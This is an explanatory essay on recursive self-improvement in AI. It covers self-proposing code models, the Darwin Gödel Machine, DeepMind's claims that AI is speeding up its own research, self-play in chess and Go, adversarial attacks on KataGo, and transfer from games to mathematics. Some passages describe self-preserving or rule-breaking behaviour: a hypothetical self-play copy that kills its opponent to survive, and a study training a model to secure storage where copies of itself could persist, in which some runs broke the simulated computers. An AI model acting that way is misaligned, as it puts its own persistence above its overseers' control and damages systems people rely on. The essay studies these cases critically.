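*AGI Preschool* (Bugaj and Goertzel, 2009) proposed virtual preschools for both teaching and evaluating early AI systems. However, a system could do well on the tests simply because it had practised the same activities.

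### A model that sets its own programming problems

A program that chose its own lessons would not need to wait for a human teacher. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way. One model both proposes programming problems and tries to solve them, and the computer runs the code to check the answers.

Every problem involves a program, an input and an output. Take a program that doubles a number and adds 1, so that an input of 3 gives 7. The solver may face any of three tasks:

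- **Deduction:** given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given some pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. The computer then tries it on pairs that the solver hasn't seen.

The computer first runs each proposed program to check that it works, uses no forbidden software packages and gives the same output when run twice. The process can start from a single program that returns its input.

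The proposer's score depends on how often the solver succeeds. If the solver gets a problem right in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the proposer receives

1 − *p* when *p* is between 0 and 1, and 0 when *p* is exactly 0 or 1.

If the solver succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10, the proposer's reward is 0.7. The proposer gets nothing for a problem that the solver always or never solves. The reward is highest for problems that the solver almost always fails, such as 0.9 for one success in ten, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

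This is very close to a competitive game. Leaving aside some penalties for wrong or badly formatted answers, the solver's average score is *p* and the two scores add up to 1, so one role gains what the other loses. The exception is that neither role scores anything on an impossible problem, because otherwise the proposer could win by asking only impossible questions. Practice on code can therefore also be practice at a competitive game. Unlike chess, which is always played on the same board, this game is played over programs, which can be about almost anything a computer can do.

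Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard programming and mathematics problems that they had not used in this training. The numbers are average percentages of correct answers. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network.

| Starting model | Programming before | Programming after | Maths before | Maths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
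| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

The maths gains are the most interesting because the models had practised only on code. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 15.2 points in maths, while comparable models trained on programming problems chosen by people gained an average of 0.65. This is much better evidence of transfer than anything EURISKO produced, though maths and programming are fairly closely related.

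The "zero" in the title refers only to the practice problems. Every model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing and code, and some of the improvement may have come from learning to use that knowledge better. Results from the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen model support this interpretation. Absolute Zero raised its maths score from 27.5 to 38.4, but the version that Qwen's developers had fine-tuned in the usual way already scored 37.0. The method may have replaced an ordinary stage of training without improving much on it.

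The weakest starting models also gained least. The 3-billion model seemed to level off on the kinds of problem it practised while the larger ones were still improving, and Llama hardly improved. A seed AI is supposed to start from almost nothing, but these results suggest that setting itself problems works best for a model that already knows a lot. The models didn't change their own learning method, so this is weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's terms.

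### A program that rewrites its own tools

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a seed AI. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design in which a program must prove that a rewrite of itself is an improvement before making it. Such proofs are impossible in practice for almost any real change, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

What rewrites itself is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software around it: tools, instructions and a way of working. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing entire files. The system then repeats four steps:

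1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model reads the records of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

An agent doesn't have to be better than its parent to enter the archive. This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection to selection by results, because an agent that performs poorly can still have successful descendants.

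To choose parents, the system gives an agent with score *α* (between 0 and 1) and *n* working children the weight

1 / [(1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5)))(1 + *n*)]

and picks agents with probability proportional to their weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves only 30 per cent but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent next.

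After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of reported faults in real software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On the full test of Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short pieces of text. They had also learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. In the line of agents that led to the winner on SWE-bench, performance twice fell before improving.

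Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one feature missing, and tested them on a smaller set of Polyglot tasks than the one used for the 30.7 per cent score.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: each change builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

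The second row bears directly on O'Regan's worry. In that version, the agents improve but the improver stays the same. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, while the full system gained 30. About a third of the full gain therefore depended on letting improved agents make the next improvements, which is modest evidence of recursive self-improvement.

The 11 extra points are uncertain. Each score is based on at most 200 tasks, so luck alone could shift the difference by five points or more. The full run also cost about $22,000, against $10,000 for the version with the fixed improver. The Polyglot result is more reliable, because three runs of the full system had similar scores, averaging about 41 per cent.

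Some of the improvements carried over to other programming work. The best agent from SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, while the first agent solved only 19 per cent with the same model. But the best agent from Polyglot scored 36.8 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only slightly more than the first agent's 35.6 per cent with that model.

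The system could not change its language model or its way of choosing parents. In the formula for self-improvement, these are parts that the others do not improve, and they limit how far the rest can go. For example, an agent with better tools is still limited by the ability of its language model.

Later systems have relaxed some of these restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the success of an agent's descendants instead of the agent's own score. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a newer system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and has made gains in several domains.

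Yudkowsky was right to expect a lot from code, since a system that gets better at programming can also get better at rewriting itself. Getting better at chess doesn't help with that. But O'Regan was right that the standard for judging improvement has to come from outside the system. Absolute Zero relies on a computer that runs its answers to check them, and the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on faults that people found in real software.

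### Is AI now speeding up AI research?

The Darwin Gödel Machine did not modify its language model. In a larger version of the loop, now running at the leading AI companies, AI models help researchers build the next model. People at Google have given very different accounts of its effects.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant "end-to-end" acceleration of AI research and development, meaning acceleration of the whole process of producing a better model. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

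A Russian article on the report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), reports that AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88 per cent of changes still needed human correction. The share of changes that staff handed over entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September. The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior staff and an index of Gemini's performance on 92 tests. The index had grown by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30 per cent increase in the rate was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

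On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, gave a more dramatic account. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) adds that Google intends to keep people overseeing the process because it worries about losing control.

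The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kavukcuoglu spoke several weeks after the report, when Google had released more models. He also used "recursive self-improvement" loosely, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, whereas a seed AI would do that work itself. In an October interview in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the industry was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, but that such loops already ran alongside researchers in various parts of model development.

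Large gains in one part of the work can also have a small effect on the whole. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *k* times faster, the total time falls to

(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*

of what it was. Suppose writing code is a quarter of the work of building a model, and AI makes it ten times faster. The project still takes 77.5 per cent as long as before. Google has a real example. According to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, its AlphaEvolve system improved a calculation used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut the total training time by only about 1 per cent. That calculation evidently took up only about a twentieth of the time.

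Neither account comes from a neutral party. The head of a company has reason to tell customers and investors that progress is fast, while a company can more easily release a model as safe if it finds little acceleration. The report's numbers are more useful than Kavukcuoglu's general statement, but a survey of 12 people and a few months of index scores could easily miss a moderate speed-up. The most reasonable reading is that AI was helping noticeably by the autumn of 2026, but nobody had yet shown that it was making the whole process much faster.

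Many researchers expect that to change soon. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* mentions an October report by Gladstone AI, in which most of the researchers interviewed, including some from Anthropic and DeepMind, expected recursive self-improvement within three to twelve months. For now, people at Google DeepMind choose the research directions, design the experiments and work out why training runs fail. Much of the outside standard O'Regan asked for is therefore still human judgement.

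## Can a program improve without limit by beating copies of itself?

If people have to approve every change, a self-improving program can't improve faster than they can review its changes. A contest between two versions of the program might remove this limit, because the rules of the game determine which version is better. Matt Mahoney, a programmer on the SL4 list, proposed such a contest in June 2008 and gave several reasons why it might not work.

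### Chess to the death

Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement, however simple. He excluded random changes followed by an outside test of fitness, and agents that receive instructions on how to improve. He later added that the parent alone must decide which of its children are fit. The Darwin Gödel Machine would fail this condition because its programming tests come from outside.

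One of his arguments against self-improvement was that a program cannot output another program of greater algorithmic complexity, meaning one whose shortest description is longer. Peter de Blanc answered with a counterexample. Suppose a machine copies itself and adds 1 to a model number in the copy's memory, and each copy does the same. The first machine would have infinitely many different descendants, but only finitely many machines have descriptions as short as its own, so some descendants must be more complex. Complexity in this sense is a poor measure of ability, though. A higher model number doesn't make a machine more capable, and a very short program could play perfect chess by searching every line to the end, if it had almost unlimited time.

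Stuart Armstrong, another member of the list, had offered a crude model, apparently of agents that start with an artificial handicap and remove it. He argued that simple programs could improve themselves without evolution, and that people had approximate ways to measure intelligence above the human level. He admitted there was a "big hole" between these two points, since nobody had shown this kind of self-improvement in anything as intelligent as a person. Mahoney replied in a post on 20 June that the handicapped agents would have to recognise whether their offspring had lost the handicap, and could never surpass the original agent.

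Mahoney also rejected tests such as winning an election or making a hit film, because he didn't see how voters or filmgoers could test for an intelligence greater than their own collective one. His reason is doubtful, because spectators can see who won a race that none of them could run. His own proposal relies on the same fact, since he looked for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring huge numbers, proving theorems or winning at chess.

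In the chess version, an agent makes a randomly modified copy of itself, the two play, and the loser dies. After many rounds, the survivor should be very good at chess. Mahoney saw several problems.

The copy might not follow the rules. A random change could produce an agent that kills its opponent after losing its queen, and that agent would survive. A referee could prevent this, much as Lenat's uneditable code protected EURISKO's scores. But then the parent would no longer be the only judge.

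The agents might also solve chess, and once both play perfectly, no copy can do better. Mahoney considered replacing chess with a task that can always get harder, such as factoring ever longer numbers, but objected that no problem is provably hard. People believe factoring is hard only because many have tried and failed to find a fast method.

This goes too far, because mathematicians have proved, for example, that the time needed to solve chess on an *n*-by-*n* board grows exponentially with *n*. But Mahoney's better point was that a hard family of problems has many easy members. In one such family, the task is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to 0. If the list is 1, 2, 3 and so on, the answer is obviously no. He concluded that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

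His last idea was to let the agents make up problems for each other, as Absolute Zero later did with code. He thought the contest itself would fail, because most random changes make a program worse and a contest may be too unreliable to pick out the few that help.

### How many games does it take to find a better copy?

Mahoney gave no numbers for this objection, but an example shows how serious it is. Suppose that 10 per cent of copies are better than their parent and win 55 per cent of their games against it. The other 90 per cent are worse and win 45 per cent. Nobody can tell which is which except by playing. If a better copy survives with probability *a* and a worse one with probability *b*, the share of better copies among the survivors is

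0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9*b*)

In a match of several games, the copy survives if it wins more than half of them.

| Games in the match | Better copies that survive | Worse copies that survive | Share of survivors that are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 12% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 38% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.07% | 99% |

When a match is a single game, Mahoney's fear is justified. Nearly half of all copies would replace their parents, and 88 per cent of those replacements would be worse, so the program would deteriorate. Even with 101 games per match, most replacements would be worse than their parents. Better copies become the majority of replacements only when a match lasts about 160 games.

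A stricter rule also helps. Requiring a copy to win at least 56 of 101 games rejects about half of the better copies but about 98 per cent of the worse ones, so better copies make up roughly 70 per cent of those that pass.

The objection therefore depends on how long a game takes. The program would need about ten matches of 1,001 games each to find a better copy, which would take roughly three hours at one second per game but more than four years at four hours per game.

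Progress would also slow as the program got better, because smaller improvements take more games to detect. If better copies won only 51 per cent of their games and worse ones 49 per cent, a match would need about 25,000 games to be equally reliable. Good changes would probably become rarer too, so the program would have to test more copies to find each one.

In September 2008, Mahoney posted to SL4 that he had written a self-improving program, which he called "rather trivial", and a draft paper defining the idea. The most successful programs that learn by playing themselves have since avoided most of the inefficiency in this example because they don't change at random.

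### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. It had no human games to study and started by playing at random. According to Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, it repeats four steps:

1. A neural network takes in the position and gives two outputs. One is a probability *pₐ* for each possible move *a*. The other is a value *v*, its estimate of the final result, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
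2. A search explores what might happen next by simulating lines of play. It favours moves that have a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has seldom tried. After many simulations, the share of visits to each move gives a new set of probabilities, *πₐ*.
3. The program uses these new probabilities to choose moves for both sides until the game ends, with a result *z*.
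4. Training adjusts the network so that its value moves closer to *z* and its move probabilities move closer to the *πₐ* from the search.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The first is a tempting capture that loses the queen a few moves later. The search finds this loss and, out of 1,000 simulations, runs 250 on the first move, 700 on the second and 50 on the third. The new probabilities are therefore 25, 70 and 5 per cent. Training the network on them makes it favour the second move before any search. The next search starts from better guesses, runs fewer simulations on the capture, and can find subtler mistakes.

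The training step reduces a single number, the loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *πₐ* log *pₐ* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network's value was 0.2 and the program won, this term is 0.8², or 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. In the example it is about 1.10 at first and would fall to 0.75 if the probabilities matched exactly. In the third term, *θ* stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network and *c* is a small constant. This term keeps those numbers from growing too large, which makes the network less likely to memorise its practice games.

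The only information Mahoney's tournament gets from a match is who survived. AlphaZero learns from every position in every game, using search to work out how to change. AlphaGo Zero, a version for Go that DeepMind had announced two months earlier, still included a contest a little like Mahoney's, in which a new version had to score 55 per cent against the best one so far to replace it. AlphaZero dropped this test and kept updating a single network, so the contest was evidently not essential.

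AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It overtook the shogi champion Elmo in under two hours, and took eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. These times are short partly because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games, and a single chip would need more than two years to generate as many games as they did in four hours.

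AlphaZero is also evidence against Peter Voss's argument that generality reduces performance. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong. Only the method is general, though, because DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game.

### Does this count as recursive self-improvement?

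AlphaZero does improve itself in one respect. A better network makes the search better, and the better search produces better training data for the next network. But AlphaZero never changes its learning rule or the design of its search, so Yudkowsky would call this weak self-improvement.

The answer also depends on the definition used. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some people apply the term to any feedback in which a model's abilities contribute to its improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for growth without human help. METR avoids the term and asks whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

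AlphaZero has the feedback but can't accelerate forever, since each of its games has a best possible way to play. Many experts believe that perfect chess ends in a draw, so the 72 draws against Stockfish may mean that both programs were nearing Mahoney's ceiling. The ceiling seems further away in Go. DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero was still getting stronger late in a 40-day run, when it passed the version that had beaten the world's top player, Ke Jie.

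### Going round in circles

Playing more games makes the result of a match more reliable, but that doesn't help if beating the previous version isn't a sign of progress. If a program always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, a copy that always plays paper will beat it in every game, and a copy that always plays scissors will beat that one in every game. The copy that beats scissors every time always plays rock, so after three perfect victories the program is back where it started.

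Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain when this can happen. A game is **transitive** if each player has a rating *f*, and the advantage of player *v* over player *w* is simply

*f(v)* − *f(w)*

In a transitive game, a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. In a purely cyclic game, a player's losses to some opponents balance its wins against others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

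Suppose programs A, B and C have ratings of 0, 1 and 2. On ratings alone, C should beat both the others. Now add a cyclic part that gives B an extra 3 points against A, C an extra 3 against B, and A an extra 3 against C. B still beats A, and C still beats B, but A now beats C by 1 point despite having the lowest rating. If the cyclic part were worth only 1 point, C would still beat A. A cycle appears only when the cyclic part is large enough to exceed the difference in ratings.

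The result of self-play depends on the kind of game. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that self-play can be proved to reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, in zero-sum games where both players see everything, such as chess. In poker, where players hide their cards, self-play may swing from one strategy to another and leave the program easy to beat. The proof assumes an idealised learner, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for a real neural network, even in chess or Go.

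One remedy is to train against a population of programs. Balduzzi and colleagues developed a method that matches each program with opponents that lead it to build on its strengths. The method did much better than ordinary self-play on Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields, and on a related game. Both games have many cycles because no division is best against every other.

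Such remedies can make a program easier to beat in some games. *GARIP* (2026) describes a method that keeps a learner close to a running average of its earlier versions. It helped in games where ordinary self-play cycles through the same strategies. But in a board game without such cycles, a newly trained opponent beat the ordinary program in 25 per cent of games and the GARIP version in 43 per cent.

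There was also some reason to think that cycles weren't a problem for very strong players. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that real games become more transitive as skill increases. In their picture, mediocre players form many cycles, represented by the wide middle of the top, while the best players, at the narrow tip, mostly form a single ranking.

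### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. As the attacker improved, it faced stronger versions of KataGo that searched further ahead.

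The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this tactic with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker.

The second one led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. It won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which would take more than an hour a move on good home equipment. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before it lost the ring.

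The attacker is so weak at ordinary Go that human amateurs beat it. KataGo beats the amateurs, and the attacker beats KataGo, so a cycle exists even at a superhuman level. A Go expert on the research team learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot the enormous advantage of nine free stones.

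This is a serious warning for a seed AI that tests rewrites by playing its previous version. If both versions have the same blind spot, neither will exploit it, so the match will never reveal it. Years of self-play and use by many Go players hadn't exposed KataGo's blind spot.

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start a small fraction of its practice games. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. But after more training, the attacker used a variant of the trick to win 47 per cent of games against a version of KataGo trained this way.

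Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was a later version of KataGo that had practised much more on the special positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and then a new attacker learned to beat KataGo. The third was a Go program that used a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original type caused the weakness. The table gives the results against a strong new attacker when the defender searched about 65,000 positions per move.

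| Defence | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| More practice on special positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The nine rounds are close to the endless contest Mahoney had in mind. By the end, the defender could beat all the attackers it had trained against, but not the latest one. Most of the new tricks were variations on the ring, and a person would find them no harder to handle than the original. The defender had apparently learned each variation separately without learning the general idea.

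The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack. Another new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the defender from the nine rounds when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when the defender searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues suspect, but did not test directly, that self-play itself causes the vulnerability, because a program whose only opponent plays the same way it does is unlikely to explore unusual positions. They suggest training against a population of opponents, or finding attacks with less computing, since the attackers in the nine rounds used 18 times as much as the defender.

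Self-play made KataGo far better than people at ordinary Go, but its wins against copies of itself were weak evidence of how it would do against a player with very different habits.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero revived an older argument about how suddenly AI might improve. Yudkowsky expected that one system could rapidly overtake the rest of the world, a scenario he called "foom". The economist Robin Hanson thought this unlikely. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges.

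Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view. As Yudkowsky understood it, that view holds that progress depends mostly on accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies, so no single project should get far ahead. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than earlier versions without using centuries of human Go knowledge. It used one neural network where they had used two, and it became superhuman after three days of self-play. Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years. Yudkowsky pointed out that this had happened without a program redesigning itself, and admitted that he would have bet against such fast progress.

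Hanson replied that the important question was how quickly one system could improve across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and he regarded AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. He argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of these tools, and that managing the complexity is the hard part. He thought human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

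Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system suited to self-play. This matters more than he allowed, because three days of training were enough when the program could play millions of games and determine each result instantly from the rules. It couldn't learn to run a hospital that way, since nobody has a perfect simulator of a hospital. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and called it a new assumption, that AI cannot quickly learn the facts people have gathered about the world. He wanted people to watch for evidence against it.

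Language models have since provided some evidence, though it doesn't fit either man's view neatly. One fairly simple design handles a huge variety of tasks, which counts against Hanson's emphasis on complicated combinations and makes his estimate of centuries look much too long. But the models got their breadth from training on human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without.

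### Language models that revise their own play

A language model can also avoid the random changes used in Mahoney's tournament, because it can read the record of a lost game and suggest what went wrong. *Agents of Change* (Belle, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) tested this in *Settlers of Catan*, a board game in which players collect resources, trade and build until one wins by reaching 10 points. The language models played against a conventional program that looks two moves ahead and never changes, rather than against copies of themselves.

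In one system, a model studied the results of its games, searched the web for advice, and rewrote the instructions it would follow in the next games. It revised the instructions ten times, playing five games on a small version of the board after each revision. It then played ten new games on the full board using the best instructions.

| Model | Average points at first | With revised instructions | Wins in ten games |
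|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 4.4 | 1 |
| Mistral Large | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0 |

Claude nearly doubled its score and did much better than with human-written instructions, which gave it 4.1 points. Its revisions set out detailed plans, while Mistral's mostly reacted to the last few games. As with Absolute Zero, the model that gained the most was already capable.

The improvement in points is clearer than the improvement in wins. One win in ten is consistent with a true winning rate anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent. Five games per revision is also very few for choosing the best of ten versions in a game with dice, as the chess example suggests.

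The second system comes closer to a seed AI. It started from a blank file and wrote the code for a Catan player, using separate models to analyse games, research strategy and edit the code. The results are hard to interpret. For Claude, the paper gives an average of 2.8 points in one place and 6.1 in another, against 2.3 for random play, and neither figure matches the 40 per cent improvement it reports. It also gives the score of the best of ten versions, apparently from the same games used to select that version. If all ten versions were equally good, the highest score would typically be about one and a half standard errors too high.

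These models are now old, and GPT-6 Astra's success at building its own tools for ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a current model would do much better. But a stronger model's success would only show that the method works when the system starts with more ability. Researchers need to follow one system through many rounds to find out whether the gains continue.

*Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) did this with a small language model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The model had no opponent. It wrote code to explore a network of simulated computers and free up storage space, where copies of itself or its data could in principle survive. Only attempts that gained space were used to train its next version.

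In separate tests, the original model gained about 5.2 gigabytes of space per run. After one round of retraining, it gained 18.1 gigabytes. The next eleven rounds added only about 7.5 gigabytes in total, and the third and ninth versions did about equally well. Retraining used all the data from earlier rounds, so the slowdown wasn't due to the model forgetting what it had learned.

Dodgson and colleagues argue that when survival is the test, a program can't score well without real success. This claim is too strong, because a program can also free up space by deleting files that somebody needs. Some runs ended because the model had broken the simulated computers.

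## Does skill learned in games carry over to other tasks?

A program that kept improving at Go but could do nothing else would be a poor seed AI. Practice at games helps a seed AI only if some of the skill carries over to other tasks, especially programming, which has less in common with a game than another game does.

### From one game to another

AlphaZero's success at chess, shogi and Go isn't an example of skill carrying over between games, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each. The learning method did carry over, but people had written that method.

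Programs that train on many games at once can carry some skill to new ones. In 2021 DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates huge numbers of games. The agents learned without any human text and made progress in many games that DeepMind had kept out of training, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. But all the games took place in the same kind of world, with the same body and controls, so the agents weren't tested on anything as different as algebra. SIMA 2, which DeepMind presented in 2025, follows instructions in commercial video games, including some it didn't train on. But it uses Google's language model Gemini, which gave it a large head start.

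Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by having it play tic-tac-toe against itself. The trained model then played Connect Four better than the original model did, without having practiced that game.

It also got better at Mini Hanabi, a cooperative card game with no lines to complete and no forks. The model must therefore have learned something more general than tactics for tic-tac-toe, perhaps how to plan over several turns. Another version, trained on tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and Mini Hanabi, improved by 28.7 per cent at a larger poker game and 22.9 per cent at a larger form of Hanabi.

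A language model can sometimes adapt to a new game without any change to its network. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) describes an agent that trained on Minesweeper and then, with its network fixed, improved over repeated attempts at FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid. An agent trained on FrozenLake likewise improved at Minesweeper. A program like AlphaZero has to be retrained to become skilled at a new game.

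### From poker to mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether playing competitive games could make language models better at mathematics. The models played three text games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck.

On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then its move. After a win, training makes everything the winner wrote slightly more likely, and after a loss it does the opposite. Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so the method compares each result *R* with the average result *b* for that game and side:

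*A* = *R* − *b*

If the player who moves first averages 0.4, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, subtracting that average makes a win count for 0.6 and a loss for −1.4. Without this correction, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only moves, and its score on general reasoning fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

Liu and colleagues then gave the models eight tests, six in mathematics and two that also cover science and other subjects. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

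| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

A gain of ten points is remarkable for games that contain almost no mathematics, but only base models made large gains. Base models have learned to continue a text but have not been trained to follow instructions or answer questions. The last two models had already had such training, and they gained 2 points or less.

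Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4 per cent, almost as high as training on all three games together. Kuhn poker has only three cards and very little strategy to learn, so most of the improvement probably came from something else, such as a habit of working through a problem before answering.

The game results support the same conclusion. The base model won 17.5 per cent of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player that moved at random won 24.5 per cent. The base model presumably often failed to give a valid move. After self-play, it won 59.5 per cent across six games, three of them new. The "instruct" model, which had ordinary training instead of game training, won 57.6 per cent.

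Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to patterns of reasoning. They had another model, GPT-4.1, classify 290 game records and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, 72 per cent of the game records and 71 per cent of the solutions involved splitting a problem into cases. Calculations of expected value appeared in 78 per cent of the game records but only 28 per cent of the solutions, which makes sense because few mathematics problems need them. These figures fit the explanation but don't establish it. The model trained on games had already read many solutions that split a problem into cases before it played poker, so games may only have made it use the method more often.

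### From Snake to geometry

*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used simple arcade-like games and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can interpret pictures as well as text. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board. In Rotation, the model sees two views of an object and has to decide whether the object has turned 90 or 180 degrees.

The training was less competitive than it sounds. Rotation has no opponent. For Snake, another program played the game to produce 36,000 positions, and the language model earned its reward by naming the best and worst move in each.

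| Test | Before | Snake | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 50.6 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning about scenes of simple objects | 54.9 | 82.6 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| University subjects | 45.7 | 46.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

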